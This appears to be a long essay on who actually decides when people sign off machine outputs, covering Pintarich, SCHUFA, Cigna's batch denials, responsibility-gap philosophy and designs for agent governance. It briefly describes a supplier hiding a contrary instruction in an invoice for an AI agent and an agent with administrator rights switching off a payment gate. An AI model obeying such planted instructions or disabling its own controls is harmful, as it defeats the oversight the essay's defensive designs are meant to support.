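Many organizations use a machine's output only as advice and leave the decision to a person. Suppose a bank's software marks a loan application "refuse", and a clerk with the power to overrule it presses "confirm" a second later. She has confirmed every recommendation for a year. Under the bank's procedures, the clerk refused the loan, but the applicant may well think the software did.

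Courts have used two tests for what counts as a decision. Under the first, a decision requires a mental process of considering the matter and reaching a conclusion. The clerk may not have done that, and the software has no mind, so perhaps nobody decided. Under the second, a decision is whatever settles the matter for the person concerned. The software's "refuse" is then the decision, because the applicant's loan depends on it.

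### The tax letter in Pintarich

In November 2014, an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1,157,000, including A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men. He then typed some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it produced before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

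Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't decide the matter again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected his argument by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear his whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve cancellations above $75,000, and he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself.

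Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether Celantano had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision, and he answered yes to both. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it unread, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. His test would not validate every official-looking document, and people could still safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher.

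The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much agencies now automate. The majority's test also, awkwardly, makes it easier for an agency to take back a letter if its staff paid little attention when they sent it. Pintarich might have done better with a claim in contract, or one based on his reliance on the letter, but he raised those arguments too late for the court to consider them.

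### The credit score in SCHUFA

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents.

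SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

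In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly because article 22 of the GDPR covers anything that significantly affects a person. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It did not ask whether anyone at SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, had considered the loan that OQ applied for.

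The court was also concerned that people like OQ would lose a protection when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have to explain the refusal but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Under the ruling, a score's status depends on how the customer uses it. If one bank nearly always follows SCHUFA's scores and another gives them little weight, the same score is a decision at the first bank and an assessment at the second. The status of GitHub's Copilot reviews also varies between companies, but an administrator chooses it. By contrast, a bank's habits can make a score a decision under the law even if nobody chose that and the bank's contract with SCHUFA describes the score as information.

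### Rulings and reforms up to 2026

In February 2025, the same EU court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would change when automated decisions are allowed, but not what counts as one.

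An Australian case has since given more weight to effects. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, sent the platform X a "complaint notification" that affected a user, Celine Baumgarten. A tribunal found that the notification was a decision it could review, because it had the content of a formal removal notice and a practical effect on her interests. The Full Federal Court upheld the finding, according to the law firm Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent*. The case did not involve automation, and it doesn't overrule *Pintarich*. The majority in *Pintarich* had already said that cases about which decisions a court can review gave little help in deciding whether an officer had used a power.

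That distinction suggests a way to reconcile the two tests. A person's ability to challenge an outcome should depend on how it affects her, because she needs a remedy whether or not anyone thought about her case. What went on in somebody's mind matters to the separate question of whether a human made the decision. The loan applicant could then challenge the clerk's refusal as a decision, on the ground that no human had made it. Kerr used the term "purported decision" for an act that looks like a decision and may have practical effects until a court sets it aside.

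Australian legislation can also directly give a computer's output the status of a decision. A 2011 law on business names already does this, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials that any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. A royal commission called for one in 2023 after finding that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, was unlawful. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported that the government included a framework for automated decisions among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced in September, would make such a framework mandatory.

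From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian duty will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies how they use automation in decisions that could significantly affect people. The law firm Hamilton Locke's guide *Transparency in automated decision-making* notes that the duty is not limited to fully automated decisions, so a company can't avoid it just by having an employee confirm the system's output.

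### A doctor's name on a computer's denial

The best-documented case of people signing a machine's results is from 2022, at the American health insurer Cigna. Its system, PxDx, compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the system flagged claims that didn't match, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

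Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. One of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial letter, which described the test as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

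Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters little here, because the same question would arise if a doctor signed denials from a printed list at the same speed.

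In that lawsuit, Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected this argument at an early stage, when a court has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. On those allegations, PxDx denied the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee PxDx. The allegations remain unproven. Lawyers were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027.

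California already had a rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies this rule explicitly to AI, so software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. When an insurer writes to the treating doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A name alone would not have helped van Terheyden much, since his letter already had one, but the duty to consider his circumstances might have.

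Clinical records now raise a milder version of the problem. Many doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to sign. Unlike Cigna's reviewers, the doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with her memory. She will probably notice a symptom the program made up, but she may miss an omission, especially if she signs twenty notes at the end of the day. Suppose a patient said he had stopped taking a blood thinner and the draft leaves this out. The note is only an assessment, but the next doctor may rely on it when prescribing, partly because a colleague signed it.

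### What makes a sign-off a real decision

SB 1120 and the Cigna case suggest that a person needs enough time, the right information, competence, and freedom to refuse in order to decide, though each of these requirements is harder to apply than it seems.

Time is the easiest to measure, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. But no minimum suits every case. If an insurer's doctors had spent six months studying the research before concluding that a certain test is useless for a certain condition, one second might be enough to confirm that a claim falls under their rule. The doctors would have made a real decision about the test in general, but a patient in California is entitled to a decision about her own circumstances, which takes longer. The difference mattered for Van Terheyden, whom Cigna faulted for lacking a documented deficiency when he could hardly have had one before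 the test.

A reviewer also needs information that could show her the recommendation is wrong. A doctor with ten minutes for a 400-page medical record might read a summary by the same AI system that recommended denial. Government ministers rely on officials' summaries all the time, and we still regard the decisions as theirs, but the doctor's summary can contain the same error as the recommendation. If the system overlooked a treatment that had already failed, the summary will probably omit it too, and the denial will look reasonable. She should therefore check at least one source the system didn't write, such as the treating doctor's letter.

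SB 1120's competence requirement would stop a dermatologist from ruling on heart surgery. The meaning of competence is less clear when a system reads scans better than any radiologist in the hospital. If a radiologist overrules the system whenever she disagrees, patients may do worse. She can still notice that a scan belongs to someone else, or that the patient is too frail for the operation such a scan would normally lead to. The hospital could accurately record the reading as the system's and the treatment decision as hers, but having her sign for both would overstate what she did.

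People who are formally free to reject a recommendation may be unable to do so in practice. Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) claims that new tools in Australian aged care and disability services leave staff little capacity to override the computer. By contrast, Celantano had the legal power to cancel all the interest but didn't know it. A harder case is a bank clerk who may overrule the software but has to write a page of reasons and telephone her manager to do so, while agreeing takes one click. The bank has a fair reason for this rule, because a clerk could overrule the software to favour friends. But on a busy day the rule will push her towards agreeing. The bank could reduce the pressure by asking for a sentence of reasons whether she agrees or disagrees.

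None of these criteria limits how often a reviewer may agree with the system. Suppose an experienced loan officer studies each application and forms her own view before she looks at the recommendation. The system is right 99% of the time, so she agrees with it 99% of the time. The CJEU's condition in the SCHUFA ruling was that the lender draws strongly on the score, and she does not, because she would have reached the same conclusions without it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff follow the scores for almost all credit decisions. That might seem to include her, but frequent agreement is only evidence that a lender draws strongly on the score.

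The officer and a clerk who confirms everything act differently only when the system is wrong. Out of 1,000 applications, it makes 10 mistakes. The officer overrules those 10 and the clerk overrules none, so she agrees with the system 99% of the time and the clerk agrees 100% of the time. A clerk who overruled 10 applications at random to look independent would have about a one in ten chance of catching even one mistake.

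A bank could find out which kind of reviewer it has by occasionally inserting applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong. With a system this accurate, real mistakes are too rare to reveal much about a reviewer in a reasonable time. If a clerk confirms most of the planted mistakes, the bank has good reason to doubt that she is deciding the ordinary cases, even though nearly all of them turn out right. The bank would have to stop the planted mistakes before they reached a customer, and staff who expected them might be more careful than usual.

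## Who answers when no one decided

A bank can ask a clerk why she confirmed a recommendation, even if she can only reply that she always does. In other cases there is nobody to ask. A hypothetical housing association has to approve each empty flat before letting it. An engineer inspects the boiler, and a housing officer reads the report and approves the flat. The association then gets an AI agent that summarizes the reports and writes "no issues found" where that seems right. One officer sets up a filter that lists those flats first so that she can deal with the easy ones quickly. A year later she has left. The lettings team now offers tenants any flat on the filtered list, and the remaining officers assume that someone else approves those flats. The agent then overlooks a line about a cracked flue in one report, and the new tenant is hospitalized with carbon monoxide poisoning.

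The association's lawyer can quickly settle liability (who pays) and attribution (whose act it was). The association pays, and the letting was its act because its name is on the tenancy agreement. But the tenant also wants to know why anyone accepted that the boiler was safe, which is a question of answerability (who can give the reasons). The lettings team thought the officers had approved the flat, the officers thought the lettings team had a new procedure, and the agent only summarized a report. Blame is a separate matter, because several of these people may deserve criticism for carelessness although none of them can tell the tenant why the association accepted the boiler.

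The argument that such cases leave an accountability gap runs as follows:

1. The output had binding effect.
2. To answer for a binding act, a person has to be able to give the reasons for accepting it.
3. After a hidden status promotion, no one accepted this output, or nobody can show that anyone did.
4. So no one can answer for the output, even if someone has to pay.

### Binding effect and the reasons for it

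The first premise is open to doubt. Under the association's policy only an officer can approve a flat, so, as with the finance team's "looks fine", the agent's words could have become an approval only if the managers knew about the shortcut and let it continue. In that case the managers accepted the practice and can be asked why. The argument is therefore strongest when the approval was never valid but the outcome still binds the institution, as it does here, because the tenant has a tenancy whether or not anyone approved the flat.

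Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* poses a more serious challenge to the second premise. Kiener agrees that to answer for something is to give one's reasons, but he doesn't require much of an answer. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can still demand an answer, and the driver would wrong them by saying the accident had nothing to do with him. It may be enough for him to explain that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and were obliged to guard against that kind of harm. They can avoid blame by showing that they took care, but they still owe an answer.

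By this test, many people have to answer to the tenant, including the engineer who put the crack on page four, the lettings staff, the officers and whoever bought the agent. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He sees a different problem: nobody can hold so many people to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary.

Kiener is probably right that all these people owe the tenant something, but each can answer only for their own part. The lorry driver can explain why he was on that road at that speed. The lettings staff can explain why they offered the flat, but not why the association judged the boiler safe, because nobody there made that judgment. Together, their accounts would explain how the flat came to be let, but they wouldn't give anyone's reason for approving it. So the second premise is false of answering in general, but it holds for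 answering for an approval. The association required approval so that someone would consider the boiler.

Reasons found later don't fill this gap. Suppose a second inspection had found the flue sound. The association could then have justified letting the flat, but it still could not have claimed that anyone approved it for that reason. The agent might also explain fluently why it found no issues. At best, that would be a reason for its assessment, and the tenant would still not know why an assessment was enough for the flat to be let.

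### Learning machines and Matthias's gap

Philosophers have discussed a related gap for two decades. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that whoever had control of a machine is responsible for what it does. He illustrates the rule with a candle. If it burns normally and the user's house catches fire, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user expects that. Matthias then imagines an executive who misses an important meeting because a lift system that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale, and nobody in the building controlled it either. Matthias argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal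 with harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

Critics doubt that this is a special problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap, and he and others have suggested that the standard examples are just accidents. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that there are gaps but argues that some are welcome. Perhaps a hospital with one ventilator and two patients would be better off if no doctor had to be responsible for the choice. That reason doesn't apply to the boiler, where no one made the right decision even though it was easy.

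The housing association's gap also has a different cause from Matthias's. Its filter looks for three words and is completely predictable. If the association replaced the agent with a keyword search, the tenant would still get no reasons when she asked for them. A manager could also openly decide to rely on a very unpredictable system and explain why. Better prediction would therefore not have closed this gap, and the association can't claim that the machine was beyond its control. Any manager could have found out within a day that officers had stopped approving flats.

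### Commitments that no one made

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create their own kind of responsibility gap. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that adapts to its owner. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, but doesn't. The owner wants to know why. Amazon's technicians can check whether the program works, but they can't give a reason for the broken promise, and they can fairly say that the device is still learning. A promise is owed to a particular person, so the owner has a complaint that strangers don't have, but apparently no one to address it to.

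Löhr thinks calling this an accident doesn't help. A late lift can be bad luck, but describing some words as a promise already means saying that somebody owes something. In his view, people must either widen the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave no good way to describe what they do.

Löhr accepts that a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa is dealing with Amazon. When a business uses an agent to deal with customers, the rules that attribute the agent's messages to the business also make the business owe each customer what the agent promised. The gap Löhr describes remains mainly for assistants and companions whose statements aren't attributed to any business. Even then, the manufacturer bears some responsibility, because it chose to sell a device that says "I promise" when it could have made the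 device say "I'll try".

His point about who is owed an answer applies to approvals too. If the housing association sent its regulator a thorough report on the boiler but told the tenant nothing, it would not have accounted for itself to the person it harmed.

### Designers, old habits and missing records

The simplest reply to the whole argument is that whoever sets up a workflow answers for everything it produces. This works well when someone has openly decided that an output will count as an approval. Suppose a manager had announced that flats marked "no issues found" no longer needed an officer. She could say that she tried the agent on 500 old reports and it missed fewer faults than the officers had. That would be a reason for the rule that let this boiler through, though not one specific to the boiler. It may not satisfy someone who has a right to individual consideration, as patients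 in California do.

The reply works less well when a workflow developed without anyone designing it, as when lenders in the SCHUFA ruling came to follow a score in almost every case. The officer built the filter to sort her own work and can answer only for that. We can fairly ask the association's director to answer for not noticing what happened next. The answer may prevent another accident, but it doesn't supply the missing reason for approving the flat.

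Similar problems arise in human organizations. Committees decide things that no member would have chosen alone, and ministers answer to parliament for decisions by officials they have never met. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that among people, a chain of command settles who is ultimately responsible, but a system of many agents has no such chain. The agent that assigns the work sees little of the other agents' reasoning, and each of them sees only its own task.

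That difference seems real inside the software but smaller outside it, since the association's director is in charge of all its agents as well as its staff. But a hierarchy only determines who has to answer, and that person may have no decision to explain. A minister can ask the official who decided, and a committee can check its minutes, but the director may ask everyone below her and find that nobody considered the boiler. So the historian's reply covers collective and delegated decisions, but not cases where nobody decided. People can also drift into this without AI. A team in 1985 could have started treating an engineer's covering note as an approval. Agents make the drift easier because they can write a confident verdict on every case from their first day.

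Better records would close only part of the gap, though others will say they would close all of it. That objection arises because the third premise covers both outputs that nobody accepted and outputs that somebody accepted without leaving proof. Manji decided some of the startup's 71 approvals himself and can't say which. He had a reason for each of those, and a better log would have preserved it. In the housing case, a perfect log would only prove that nobody approved the flat, so the association needs someone to make the decision. A tenant can't tell these situations apart, since she gets no reason in either.

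### The person nearest the accident

An organization may be tempted to name someone even when no one made the decision. Suppose the association's letters automatically carry the duty officer's name. Her name is on the letter that offered the flat, although she never saw the report, and within a week the local paper prints her name.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which a person who had little control over an automated system is blamed when it fails. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

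Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators relied on to infer it stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. This made things much worse. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. But newspapers reported "human error", mostly meaning mistakes by the operators.

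In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Whether she was a crumple zone depends on how much she could have done, and a person can have limited control and still be at fault. The duty officer's case is clearer because she had no report to read and no reason to think anyone was waiting for her approval.

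A rule that some human must always answer can turn an accountability gap into a crumple zone. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against looking for a human scapegoat, a habit it attributes partly to people's need for an emotionally satisfying ending. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that calling software "agentic" can instead shift blame from companies to their models. The association could therefore conveniently blame either the officer or the AI for missing the fault, but both explanations omit that nobody had settled who approved the flats.

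### Reconstructing what many agents did

Investigators would be less likely to blame the wrong party if they could trace each step, but this is still hard when several agents are involved. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a test in which the best methods that have a model read the logs identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

In their own system, every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. After an accident, the software discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events with some of the remaining messages changed, to see whether the accident still happens. Each cause gets a grade:

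grade = 1 / (messages changed + messages held fixed)

If a single false "no issues found" got the flat let, and changing it would have prevented the letting, its grade is 1. If two agents each passed the flat and either pass would have been enough, the rerun has to change both, so each gets 1/2. If both passes were required, changing either one prevents the letting, so each gets 1. The grades therefore don't have to add up to 1. Du and Chen tested their system on a benchmark they built from the structure of real robot accidents. When an accident was nobody's fault, their system correctly named no one, while the models that read logs always named someone.

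The system can also treat a missing act as a cause. If the association had registered the officers' duty to approve each flat, the system would have shown that no officer had done so, which would have been very useful to the tenant's lawyer. But the guarantees apply only when agents influence each other solely through recorded messages, and people changed the meaning of "no issues found" through conversations and habits that no such system records. Exact reruns also require a fixed model and settings, so a company that rents its model from a provider gets only a statistical estimate.

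*The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) argues that an organization can keep every log and approval and still be unable to say what they amounted to. It compares these records to khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Many of the cords survive, but the practice of reading them has been lost. A later reader needs to find out who asked for an action, on whose authority, what evidence the system used or couldn't reach, and what resulted, all without relying on the memory of the staff. The paper is an analysis, not an experiment, but it identifies what an investigator of a hidden promotion would miss most. The association's log would fail this test because, like the finance team's, it doesn't show when the agent's words began to count as an approval.

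Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that for some groups of people and agents no amount of auditing would be enough. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- Only those who contributed to the outcome bear any.
- Nobody's share exceeds what she could foresee.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to the whole.

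The conditions conflict when people and agents respond to one another in a loop and the agents act independently enough of their supervisors' approval and knowledge. The threshold for that independence is 1 − 1/*n* in a loop of *n* members, or 0.75 for four. Roughly, if each of the four can foresee less than a quarter of the outcome, their shares can't add up to the whole.

The proof needs all four conditions, and the last is open to doubt because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among people. Kiener disagrees. If two people's acts would each have been enough to cause a crash, both can be fully responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest holding groups responsible, and they point to courts that make several defendants collectively liable for a single harm. That would help the tenant collect her money, but a group that never considered the boiler has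 no more reasons to offer than its members do.

### Accountability as a useful fiction

If no person can answer for an agent's output, perhaps people could agree to treat the agent as answerable. Fisher proposes something like this in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*. He says AI agents are not really accountable but can be accountable within a fiction, much as a living-room floor can be lava in a children's game. Developers would write the fiction and make it explicit, and they could also specify in it when the developer, the company or the user is responsible instead.

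Fisher's main example is a patient who gets the wrong drug on an AI agent's advice. The psychiatrist didn't make the decision, and blaming the agent does no good. He argues that if everyone had understood from the start that the agent was a fictional provider of care, they would have been less inclined to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the health service would have taken responsibility for its advice.

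In this example the psychiatrist and the health service fill the gap, and they could do so without the fiction. The fiction is mainly useful as a warning against trusting the agent too much. Companies are a better precedent because the law successfully treats them as persons for many purposes. But a company has money and directors whom a court can question, and the housing association's agent has neither. The proposal also needs someone to establish the fiction openly, and a hidden promotion happens because nobody established anything. A tenant who asked why her boiler passed would probably not be satisfied with a fictional apology from the agent.

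Kiener suggests, more practically, that a suitably placed person can take responsibility by declaring that she does. Others may then question her without singling her out arbitrarily. The association's director could do this. It would not give her a reason for approving the flat, but she could find out what happened, tell the tenant that nobody had considered the boiler, and explain how she let that happen when she, unlike the duty officer, had the power to prevent it.

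Agents might still help prevent such cases. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research agenda for agents that account for what they do and demand the same of people and other agents. The association would need only a small part of this. If an agent had asked which officer approved each flat before the lettings team sent an offer, staff would have noticed the missing approvals in the first week. Somebody would then have had to approve the flats or decide openly that no one needed to.

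## Where the rules that confer authority should be kept

A rule's effect depends partly on where an organization keeps it. The housing association had a sound rule about who could approve a flat, but nothing in the lettings team's filtered list depended on it. The finance team that paid on "looks fine" also had a written rule, but its payment system sent the money anyway.

Take the finance team's rule that an invoice counts as approved only when a manager approves it. The company could keep the rule in any of six places:

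- the model's training or prompt, for example as an instruction never to call an invoice approved
- the software around the model, which might give the agent a tool for commenting on invoices but none for paying them
- the gate, here a payment system that refuses to pay an invoice unless a manager's account has approved it
- the written policy, where the company actually kept it
- a contract, such as an agreement that the bank will pay only on the instructions of two listed managers
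- public law, as with California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary

| Place | Can the agent change it? | Can those affected read and contest it? | Does it state who holds the power? | Can it handle unforeseen cases? | Who can amend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or prompt | It can lose or disregard a prompt, but can't normally retrain itself | Rarely | It can, but the model can't reliably check who is who | Yes, but unpredictably | The developer, or whoever writes the prompt |
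| Surrounding software | Only if it can edit its own setup | Rarely | Only for the agent | Poorly | The engineers who run the agent |
| Gate | Only with administrator rights | Staff often can, outsiders rarely | Yes, as a list of accounts | Only by referring them to a person | Administrators |
| Written policy | Not normally | Staff can, outsiders sometimes | Yes, by job | Yes, because people interpret it | The board, or someone it appoints |
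| Contract | Only if it has authority to agree changes | The parties can | Yes, if the parties include it | Yes, by agreement or in court | The parties together |
| Public law | No | Yes, though a challenge may be expensive | Sometimes | Yes, but slowly | Legislatures, and to some extent courts |

The prompt is the weakest place for a rule that people need to rely on. An agent can lose an instruction to compaction, as Yue's apparently did, and a dishonest supplier can hide a contrary instruction in an invoice. Most of the corrections at Manji's startup relied on prompts alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a company block an agent from calling a forbidden tool rather than ask it in the prompt not to. A rule taught through training is harder to disturb, but a developer trains one model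 for thousands of customers and doesn't know who the managers are at each one.

Keeping the rules in a prompt has an advantage in unforeseen cases. After a burst pipe on a Sunday, a model might take the emergency into account and approve a plumber's invoice that has no matching order, whereas a payment system would refuse it. But the model might also approve an invoice from a plumber who made up the burst pipe.

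Controls in the agent's surrounding software are much firmer, because an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, whatever it writes. They wouldn't have helped the finance team, though, because its agent never had a payment tool. The agent wrote two words, and the clerks made the payment. A gate on payments would have helped, because it applies to any person or program that tries to pay. But anyone who controls the administrator's account, including an agent, can switch the gate off.

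A written policy can't stop anybody, but it is the best place to say who holds a power and why. A contract extends the rule to outsiders, as in the draft clauses on automated contracts, though an agent that negotiates for the company might agree to change it. The parties can prevent this by naming the people who may vary the contract. Only public law protects someone like a patient whether or not the organization agrees, but it is too general to settle who approves invoices at one company.

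A sensible company will keep the rule in at least two places, with the policy stating who may approve and the gate enforcing it. It also has to decide which version prevails if they conflict. If an administrator adds the clerks' accounts to the gate by mistake, the clerks can approve invoices but still have no authority under the policy to do so.

### Institutions outside the agents

Computer scientists were designing systems of this kind before language models became common. In an artificial institution, separate software keeps the "counts as" rules and works out what the agents' acts amount to. De Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, write each constitutive rule with four parts:

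⟨x, y, t, m⟩

Under a constitutive rule, x counts as y once event t has happened and while condition m holds. In an example auction, agents can bid by calling out a number or typing it. The institution counts both as bids and counts the highest bidder as the winner. A separate norm obliges the winner to pay. Because that norm refers only to winners and payments, the auction house can accept a new way of bidding by adding one constitutive rule, without changing the norm.

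The condition m lets a status end automatically. If Bob counts as a bidder only while he is in the room, he stops being a bidder when he leaves and loses any status that depended on being one. A company could make a manager's entry count as approval of an invoice only while the invoice stays unchanged. If the supplier raised the price, the approval would lapse, as GitHub's approvals do when someone adds a commit. "Looks fine" would never count as an approval, however often the agent wrote it, because no rule gives those words that status.

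The norms can also specify what must happen after a breach. In one of the examples, a driver must not cross a red light and, if she does, must pay a fine before a deadline. Similarly, a company could give a clerk who pays an unapproved invoice a week to get a manager's approval or recover the money. This seems better than a system that doesn't provide for breaches, which would tempt staff to record the payment as something it wasn't.

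Agents may also need to know what a status is for. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, imagine an agent that wants a book. It has to make a payment in a bookshop, but an agent programmed to look for "payment" will fail to get the book in a library. They propose that the institution list the purpose of each status, so that a newcomer can find the act that achieves its goal. An invoice agent could use such a list to learn that an approval releases money and a comment doesn't. But an agent set on finishing its task would also learn which act to attempt, so the company should publish the rule without giving the agent the power to perform that act.

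In an artificial institution, the software can apply its rules only to the kinds of event its designers listed. If a clerk tells a new colleague to pay whenever the agent outputs "looks fine", the software has no record of the conversation. It can deny the habit any official effect, but it can't detect that the habit has started.

### Agents that can only propose

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, applies a similar separation to language models. Each agent sees only the data it needs and can only propose actions. A "meta-agent", which is ordinary code despite its name, decides on the proposals by checking a list of conditions, called invariants, that must always hold. Each check ends in a pass, a rejection with a reason, or an escalation to a person.

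Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but together they come to $105,000. If each agent checks only its own figures and both spend at the same moment, they overspend. If both have to propose their spending instead, the code approves whichever proposal it handles first and rejects the other.

Sterling designed the system for a more complicated problem, the rules on which drug tests Arizona's public health programme will pay for. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result can have three detailed tests in 90 days. Suppose such a patient has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second detailed test to confirm it. A billing agent with the old data would predict that the programme will pay. But the positive result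 has moved the patient back to the lowest group, which gets one detailed test a week, so the programme won't cover a second one three days after the first. To get this right, a decision-maker needs to see both the clinic's data and the billing data.

Sterling proves that if the system starts in a state that meets all the invariants, no series of proposals can lead to a state that breaks one, even if an agent invents facts or an attacker controls the agent. This is because only the central code can change the shared data, and it checks the result of each change before making it. The code also adds exactly one entry to a log for every decision, and no one can later alter or remove an entry.

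The guarantee covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down. If those conditions don't match the company's real policy, the software will reliably enforce the wrong policy. A person who handles an escalated proposal may approve something that breaks an invariant, though she has to record the decision in the same log. Sterling accepts that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of monitoring.

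### Obligations as tokens

A log of decisions doesn't show who was supposed to decide. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, address this with an international standard for describing how organizations and their computer systems work together. The standard represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens, called burdens, permits and embargoes. A person or program holds a token until passing it on or, if the token is a burden, fulfilling it.

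Their main example is a system that matches patients with clinical trials. The matching agent has a permit to assess whether a patient is eligible and a burden to explain its assessment. The physician has the burden of deciding whether to enrol the patient, and an embargo bars every AI agent from making that decision. If the physician goes off duty, she can pass the burden to a colleague, and the system records the transfer. She can't pass on her intention to keep the patient safe, so her colleague has to form his own.

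Tokens would have exposed the housing association's problem within a week. The system would have created a burden for an officer each time a flat became empty, and listed the burdens that nobody had dealt with. Milosevic and Rabhi also require every action to be traceable to a person or organization with legal responsibility, since an agent can hold a burden but can't be sued for neglecting it.

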